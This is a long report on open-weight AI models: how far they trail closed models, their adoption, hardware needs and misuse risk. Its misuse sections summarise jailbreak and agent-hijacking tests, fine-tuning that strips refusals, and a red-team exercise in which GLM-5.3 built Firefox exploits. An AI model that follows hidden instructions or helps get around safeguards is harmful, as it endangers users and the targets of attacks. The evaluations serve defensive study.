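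In October 2025 Epoch AI gave a much lower figure, an average lag of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score, it measured the time between the first model to reach it and the first open-weight model to reach it. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was within the margin of error. For instance, DeepSeek V2 counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

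That period includes nearly two years before the end of 2024, when Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag was a year. Much of the drop from a year to three months must therefore come from the change of method.

Epoch AI changed its method again in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and counted the days since the frontier was last statistically level with it. The lag averaged four months, or six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

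The gap in points gives a rough check. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, 8 points take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

which is closer to the stricter estimate. The increase from three months to four is also well within the error range of the 2025 figure, so it is not good evidence that the lag grew.

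How far Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models depends on the comparison. Meta released it 16 months after the first GPT-4 but, by Raschka's count, only 71 days after the first closed model to match its score. By Epoch's 2025 method it had no lag, because its score was statistically level with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

All these figures leave out models that closed developers have built but not released, so open-weight models probably trail the best existing model by longer than the figures indicate.

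### Longer lags on private tests

Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark. The organisation that runs a private benchmark keeps its questions secret, so developers cannot easily train on them.

A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. For each benchmark, the analysis used a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score after a closed model had. This gave about 110 measurements of the lag.

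The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it put about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The model was roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, it did worse on some kinds of reasoning and some longer tasks. Those tests included ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of abstract puzzles, and a software engineering test that developers could not see. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not choose them because DeepSeek scored badly.

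The website *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's main index, put the same model 2.2 months behind, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

CAISI's next result was closer to the other estimates. In July, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025), a lag of about six months.

### What could explain the difference?

The longer lag on private tests suggests that open-weight developers train more heavily towards well-known tests. They may do this by training on similar tasks, without copying any questions. Some test questions may also end up in the training data by accident.

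Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that developers now train models in environments, which are simulated tasks that software can check automatically. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and their followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks Chinese companies can keep up on a test in a popular index if one of these environments resembles it.

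Lambert presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, partly because they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their results to this alone. Open-weight models are far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2, but do surprisingly well on many others that few people follow.

Open-weight models may also be worse at applying what they have learned to new kinds of problem. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests this as a reason they can seem stronger than they are. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in this view, though it is a reasonable reading of the results. It is hard to distinguish this explanation from the first using test scores alone, because a model trained on a narrow range of tasks would also do worse on unfamiliar ones.

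Some of the difference may come from the testing itself:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid Chinese companies' own APIs and use other hosts. A host may run a model with small faults that lower its score.
- Private and public tests cover different subjects. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, every test classed as reasoning was private.
- Private tests are not always fully private. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could have raised its scores.

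These problems probably explain only part of the difference, since a small hosting fault is unlikely to create a four-month gap. The private figures are also more relevant to a company choosing a model, because its own work is not on any public test. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle most in areas such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is harder to get than public code. There is little evidence yet on how far behind they are in those areas.

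### The lag in cybersecurity

Several groups have measured the lag in hacking ability separately. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on it, scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published a slightly lower estimate of four to seven months that July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence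 because it has fewer tests of this kind.

Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. These three estimates agree fairly well, considering that each group chose its own tests.

Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability could still change quickly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. That summer, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Developers can also widen the lag on purpose, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data.

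### Has the lag grown since DeepSeek R1?

The measures disagree about when open-weight models came closest to the frontier, and about what has happened since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025.

| Measure | Smallest lag | Change since R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (Progress Index, selected releases) | 64 days: Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Shorter: R1 was 130 days behind |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* (Artificial Analysis's main index) | 2.2 months: DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Shorter than the peak of 9.8 months, a month before R1 |
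| Epoch AI (Capabilities Index) | None: Llama 3.1 405B, mid-2024 | Unclear |
| AISI (hacking) | 4 months: GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Shorter: 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Around the release of R1 | Longer, on public and private tests |

The analysis of 17 benchmarks ended in May 2026, so it does not include Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro. The choice of tests must also contribute to the difference between its results and Artificial Analysis's index, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was already close to the frontier on that index in April.

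R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and matched it on several benchmarks, but not on WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine-learning problems. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), no open-weight model had matched o1-preview on WeirdML 11 months after o1-preview's release.

New kinds of model also make older tests misleading, because an open-weight model can close the gap on one set of tasks just as the leading developers move on to another. SemiAnalysis compared models on tests suited to each period and found that DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points to 95.5. But OpenAI had introduced reasoning models three months earlier, and V3 was not one. On Artificial Analysis's index, V3 has the longest lag on record.

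On the best-known public indexes, new open-weight models in 2026 clearly trailed the frontier by less at release than R1 did, but this does not show that they had caught up in general. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that they were still about seven months behind at working out from photos how to assemble IKEA furniture, and none of the private-test estimates above covers K3.1 Pro.

The lag also depends on which developers a user will consider. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. Raschka put it 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro.

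### Models that fit on a gaming graphics card

Most people cannot run K3.1 Pro or Ergo on their own hardware, so in August 2025 Epoch AI measured the lag for models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which it priced at under $2,500. These models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

One example in Epoch's data is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored less than eight months before. On the science test GPQA Diamond, it scored 71% to o1's 75%.

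Epoch had earlier estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size, so the small models' lag was not unusual. But it warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Google's Gemma 4 later had a similar lag, about a year behind Gemini on GPQA Diamond.

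## Who uses open-weight models, and what they can do with them

Developers cannot see what happens to downloaded copies of their models, so researchers have to estimate the use of open-weight models from downloads, the modified versions people upload, and traffic through companies that run models for others.

### Two studies of Hugging Face downloads

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the site's internal logs to count 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. These included models of every kind, such as image generators and speech recognisers. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. By 2025 their combined share was marginal, even when the researchers credited downloads of adapted models to the original model's developer.

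Hobbyists and online communities gained much of that share after Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, gave them an image generator to adapt, and Chinese companies gained later. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads, American developers 15.8% and unaffiliated individuals 33.8%. These figures count downloads by uploader, so a volunteer group's compressed copy of Llama does not count as American. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models had more than 22% of the downloads.

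*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked a much narrower set of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, grouped by where each developer has its headquarters. In March 2025, American models led Chinese ones by 177 million total downloads to 97 million. Chinese models overtook them in late July 2025. By March 2026, the totals were 1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe.

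China's lead comes almost entirely from Alibaba, which publishes Qwen partly to sell cloud services. Qwen models had 942 million downloads, or 82% of the Chinese total. Models from all other Chinese developers together had about 210 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama.

### What downloads, derivatives and traffic each miss

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so automated tests inflate their figures, especially for small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads they count. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot.

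Download counts can understate the use of large models, because a company can download a model once, store it and serve millions of customers from that copy. The counts also leave out downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand calculate a "relative adoption metric":

RAM = D / C

One measure of a model's popularity divides its total downloads a given number of days after release by the tenth-highest total, at the same age, among the leading models of similar size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, meaning it had about twenty times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model. DeepSeek V3.2 never scored as high as 1. American models can therefore be very popular for their size, even though China leads in total downloads.

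Derivatives are better evidence of use, because someone had to adapt the model and upload the result. Qwen was the basis for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Spam distorted the count for June 2024. Companies also have little reason to upload models they fine-tuned on private data, so the figures probably reflect use by hobbyists and researchers more than use by businesses.

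OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models through one API, records how much text each model processes. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of the open-model traffic there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although people were still downloading it in large numbers. Zero here means that no Llama model was among the month's ten busiest open models, the only ones OpenRouter gave them data for. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% within about a month of its release, with few downloads.

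Traffic data can mislead too. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its users are unrepresentative and its figures overstate the share of models that have no API elsewhere. According to Tunguz (2025), role-playing made up 80% of DeepSeek's traffic on the site in November 2025. Dataconomy reports that free promotions inflated the figures for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5.

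### Open models' share of commercial use

No one has measured the open-weight share of all commercial use. The best substitute is a series of surveys by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. For its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), the firm asked more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies which models they ran. Closed models handled 87% of the companies' workloads, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. The open share fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in late 2025, according to the survey series as collected by the website Keenable.

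Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these results. Another survey, from Andreessen Horowitz, points the same way, but that firm has a stake in OpenAI. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. The Decoder reports that more than a third preferred closed models and that this preference was growing.

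Other sources give much higher shares. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) analysed tokens and spending on OpenRouter. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers a similar service for companies that build apps, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* follows the same traffic into August 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of about 1,400 developers.

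| Measure | Source | Date | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company workloads | Keenable, from Menlo's surveys | Late 2025 | 11% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | About 20% |
| Spending on OpenRouter | Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | About 4% |
| Tokens through Vercel | Vercel | July 2026 | 36% |
| Spending through Vercel | Vercel | July 2026 | Nearly 9% |
| Tokens through Vercel | Constellation Research | 22 August 2026 | 62% |
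| Developers who use any open model | Mozilla | 2026 | 79% |

Much of the difference comes from who uses these services. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the money spent on running language models, so even if all of it went to open models, their share of the whole market would rise by only about one percentage point. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle told Eastwood that the site attracts people more willing than most to use open models, because its purpose is to let them switch between models. A large company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy access directly from the developer or a cloud company.

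Price explains the gap between tokens and spending. If open models process a share s of the tokens and cost p times as much per token as closed ones, their share of spending is

s × p / (s × p + 1 − s)

In Nagle and Yue's data, s was about 0.2. Open models cost $0.23 per million tokens on average and closed ones $1.86, so p was about 0.12. The formula gives 3%, close to the 4% they observed. Mozilla's 79% is high because it counts developers who use an open model at all, and half of those surveyed used both open and closed models.

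Some news reports have ignored these differences. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) based its headline figure on Chinese open models' peak share on OpenRouter, where they averaged 13% that year.

For companies in 2025, 11–13% is therefore the most reliable estimate, but it is probably too low for late 2026. Open models' share of tokens on Vercel's service was only 11% in April 2026, and by August eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter were open, according to Mozilla. However, both services may have changed faster than the large companies that Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz surveyed.

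Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models wherever these were cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. The estimate assumes that benchmarks measure what customers need, which is doubtful because open-weight models trail much further behind on private tests than on public ones. Switching also costs money, and Nagle accepts that some companies have valid worries about reliability and security. Others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

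### The memory a model needs

When Mozilla asked developers what makes open models hard to use, the most common answer was the cost of computing, at 27%. The memory needed to hold a model's weights is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At sixteen bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Storing the weights in fewer bits reduces these figures in proportion.

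| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Running a model takes memory for the text it is processing as well as for its weights. Even so, a model with 8 billion parameters runs at sixteen bits per parameter on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and at four bits on an ordinary laptop. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of this size, is among the most downloaded in Lambert and Brand's data.

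At sixteen bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice that means four servers with eight chips each. At four bits it fits on one such server, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars new. Cloud companies and AI developers own most such hardware, though some governments, universities and large businesses have it too. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta) together use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

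Most users of very large open-weight models access them through hosting companies. Many hosts offer the same models, and Nagle and Yue attribute their low prices to this competition. Users get a cheap service and a choice of suppliers, but not the privacy of running the model in-house.

People who want to run a model on their own hardware have to accept one weaker than the best available. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Most downloads are of far smaller models. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users with powerful hardware raised the average.

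### Use in scientific research

Scientists use open-weight models much more than companies do. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific papers for the names of language models. It then used software to exclude papers that only mentioned a model or used one only for help with writing. This left about 157,000 papers, from January 2023 to June 2026, that had used a model in their research.

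Dunivin looked separately at papers that used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, because those authors had to choose one. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family. GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%. Among papers that used several families, often to compare them, 87% included at least one open-weight family.

Among papers that used only one model family, Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices and Chinese models overall for about 60%. Llama's share of these papers fell from 12% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no apparent link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%.

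Dunivin concludes that scientists are not turning to open models on principle, because researchers in China do not use Llama and Mistral more than others do, as they would if they simply valued openness more. Price, language and quality are likelier reasons, though the study cannot separate them. The comparison between countries is less certain than the overall trend, because Dunivin could identify the institutions behind only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026.

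### Research that needs the weights

Michaelov and colleagues ruled out closed models for research on internal mechanisms. One kind of this research is probing, in which researchers train a simple program on the network's internal activity to find out whether it contains a particular piece of information. Other researchers examine individual "neurons", or trace the circuit of connections that produces a behaviour.

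Other tests need the probability of answers the model would not normally give. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and stuffs an old sweater to use instead. Researchers can check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water" as the filling, which tests whether its predictions fit the physical world. Such probabilities also help researchers estimate how confident a model is in a medical diagnosis. Asking the model for a percentage is a poor substitute, because the number it writes may not match the probabilities it calculated.

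Safety researchers also use weights to test how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it. Outsiders can run these tests freely only on models they can download.

Researchers don't always need their own servers to examine the internal activity of open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European project let them do this for free with widely used models. Closed models are sometimes the right choice. For example, a study of how chatbots affect the public should generally use the products people have.

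### The decline in disclosed training data

A model's weights alone do not show what data it was trained on. For their figures on data disclosure, Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators, who checked 2,875 of the most downloaded models, covering about half of all downloads. The share of downloads going to models that disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. About half of that fall came in the first year, when the share dropped to 58.5%. Over the same period, from 2022 to 2025, the share going to models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

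In 2022 about three quarters of downloads were of small models that classify or search text, such as Google's BERT, and these often came with well-documented data. Users have since moved towards models that generate text and images, so the share of downloaded models with well-documented data could fall even if individual developers became no more secretive. The best-known generative models are not open about their data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

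Without the training data, researchers cannot reliably tell whether a model solved a test question or had already seen the answer, so they cannot settle why open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones. They also cannot trace an error or bias to the text that caused it. Tracing it may require both the data and copies of the model saved during training.

The choices of a few developers also affect many other models. About 200 models account for nearly half of all Hugging Face downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). Anyone who fine-tunes one of them builds on what it learned from its developer's training data. Since more than two thirds of new derivatives in early 2026 were based on Alibaba's Qwen models, a fault in Alibaba's data could affect thousands of other models, and their makers would have no way to inspect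 that data for it.

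## Misuse: what published weights add to the risk

Anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who want to break into computers, defraud others or build weapons. How much the model helps them depends on the tools they already have.

### The case for concern

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train that behaviour away at little cost. OpenAI did this with its own gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

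Developers also cannot watch for abuse of downloaded copies themselves, but they could get some help from companies that specialise in hosting models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that these companies know which models they are running, so a developer could ask them to look out for abuse. Nobody can do this for copies run on private computers.

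A developer cannot recall a published model, so it has to find any problem before release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that testing is good enough for this. He quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

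How much harm this loss of control causes depends on what the model can do and what attackers could do without it. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against taking this as evidence of safety, because the models were improving quickly. The warning is sensible, but it applies equally to every release, so it does not help a developer decide which models to hold back.

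### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models, search engines and books already make possible. Their test has six steps, which they adapted from the way security specialists analyse threats. They applied it to AI that searches software for flaws automatically:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they could be lone hackers, small groups or governments.
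2. Establish how large the risk is without open models. Attackers had used automatic tools to find flaws for years, and some of the tools were free.
3. List the defences that already exist. Organisations protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw does not expose everything. They also run the same search tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, because a company reading its API logs cannot easily distinguish an attacker from a security engineer.
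5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Google was already using language models to explain what suspicious files do, and defenders can examine their own systems more closely than attackers can.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

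"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in February 2024, assessed marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology. It found that this risk was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators let people without expertise produce such images of a specific person, many of the models run on a phone, and they had already caused clear harm. Assessing marginal risk therefore does not automatically favour publishing weights.

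Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The four on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. The biology study, for example, found that an open model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was available online. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study's conclusions may still be right.

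They also acknowledged that their test is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it does not compare benefits with risks and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. Its results go out of date quickly because the evidence in step four and the assumptions in step six depend on how good the models are.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

Several releases can each pass a marginal-risk test and together add a great deal of risk. Suppose developers compare every new model with the best open-weight model already available, and publish it if the increase in risk is below some limit. After n releases, the total increase is

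d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

where each d is the increase from one release. Every d can stay below the limit while the total keeps growing. OpenAI's researchers recognised this problem when they tested gpt-oss.

Test scores from CAISI show the same pattern in hacking ability. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions.

| Model | Released | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
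|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Open | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Open | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | Open | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open | 50.5% | 40.0% |

On CVE-Bench, the best open-weight score rose by 9.3 points with R1-0528, 6.2 with gpt-oss and 8.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking. All three models would have passed a limit of ten points per release, although the score nearly doubled in ten months. On Cybench, there were two larger jumps, and then Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower.

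Kapoor and colleagues' version of the test is less open to this objection, because its second and third steps cover the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The problem arises when a developer counts earlier open-weight models as part of the existing risk, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with Chinese models. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for this, since nobody could withdraw the Chinese models and keeping gpt-oss private would have prevented only the small risk it added. But if every developer reasons this way, no developer is responsible for the combined risk of their models.

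Zhang notes that marginal-risk results can mislead because they require an agreed baseline, and a suitable one is often hard to establish. He also wants evaluators to specify the attacker's skill, money and time in advance. Otherwise two studies of the same model can disagree simply because their evaluators assumed different attackers, such as a teenager and a government.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

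In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Hijacking endangers the model's users, even if they have no bad intentions.

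The 94% figure is a poor measure of what publication adds. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, also has public weights, so the difference probably comes more from how DeepSeek trained its models. A determined attacker with the weights can also remove the refusals altogether, and so does not need a jailbreak. Weak refusals matter more for casual misuse and for companies that build products on the model. The political setting is also relevant, since CAISI did the work under a government plan to assess "adversary AI" and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance.

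In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. They gave K3 and other models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

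The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help from them. K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. K3 could therefore be more useful to a criminal without special access, despite its lower scores. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no defenders, alarms had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a way in.

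Safeguards on Chinese models have not improved consistently. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak and hijack than other Chinese open-weight models but still helped develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. These results are compatible because a model can resist crude jailbreaks and still answer technical questions that have both harmless and harmful uses.

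### GLM-5.3 and six versions of Firefox

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, after the model's release, simple techniques still got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

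Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox's security fixes before the fixes reach users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use that code to attack people still waiting for the update. They played the part of an unskilled hacker, used only information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and gave the model up to 48 hours.

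It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Once a user visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer, possibly including saved passwords. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, though the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

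The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. A first attacker would probably have to pay for some of that preparation, while later attackers could reuse the work. Ament and colleagues spent about the same on Google's Chrome and never broke in. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a better model or better instructions might succeed.

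Anthropic had already demonstrated a similar ability on Windows with Mythos, a closed model whose users Anthropic chooses, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. The study makes the 2024 finding of low marginal risk by Kapoor and colleagues out of date, because a published model can now do work that used to require an expert or special access to a closed model. The study involved no real victims, however, so it is not the evidence of malicious use that they looked for.

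### What attackers have used so far

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published evidence of real attacks in a post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion, most of it originally made for authorised security tests. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

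This software needs a language model to direct it. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the spread of these programs, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply access to closed models without the developer's permission. The agency did not estimate how many attackers used each source, so its report cannot show how many attacks would have failed without published weights. Some attackers could presumably have switched to a reseller, but their access would have been less dependable, because a developer can find and close a reseller's accounts but cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

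According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools did only what a typical attacker could already do. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also easy to detect, at least for now. The agency thought that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Three weeks earlier, officials had warned of a surge in newly discovered software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The later report is consistent with this, because the attacks it described relied on old weaknesses such as forgotten passwords and keys. By late 2026, there was good evidence that criminals used open-weight models, but little that these models had let them do anything new.

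### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so an attacker only needs to undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to keep that knowledge out from the start. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data for some of the models. A keyword search picked out suspicious documents, and a small AI model then reviewed them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

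The filtered models contained much less knowledge about biological threats than the unfiltered ones and did just as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted much of the researchers' effort to restore that knowledge, holding up for as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

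The approximation for training compute gives a sense of how large that attack was:

C ≈ 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A single H100 chip could do this in less than a day. The filter would therefore frustrate a casual attacker, but the experiment does not show how well it would work against a well-funded group with its own technical documents.

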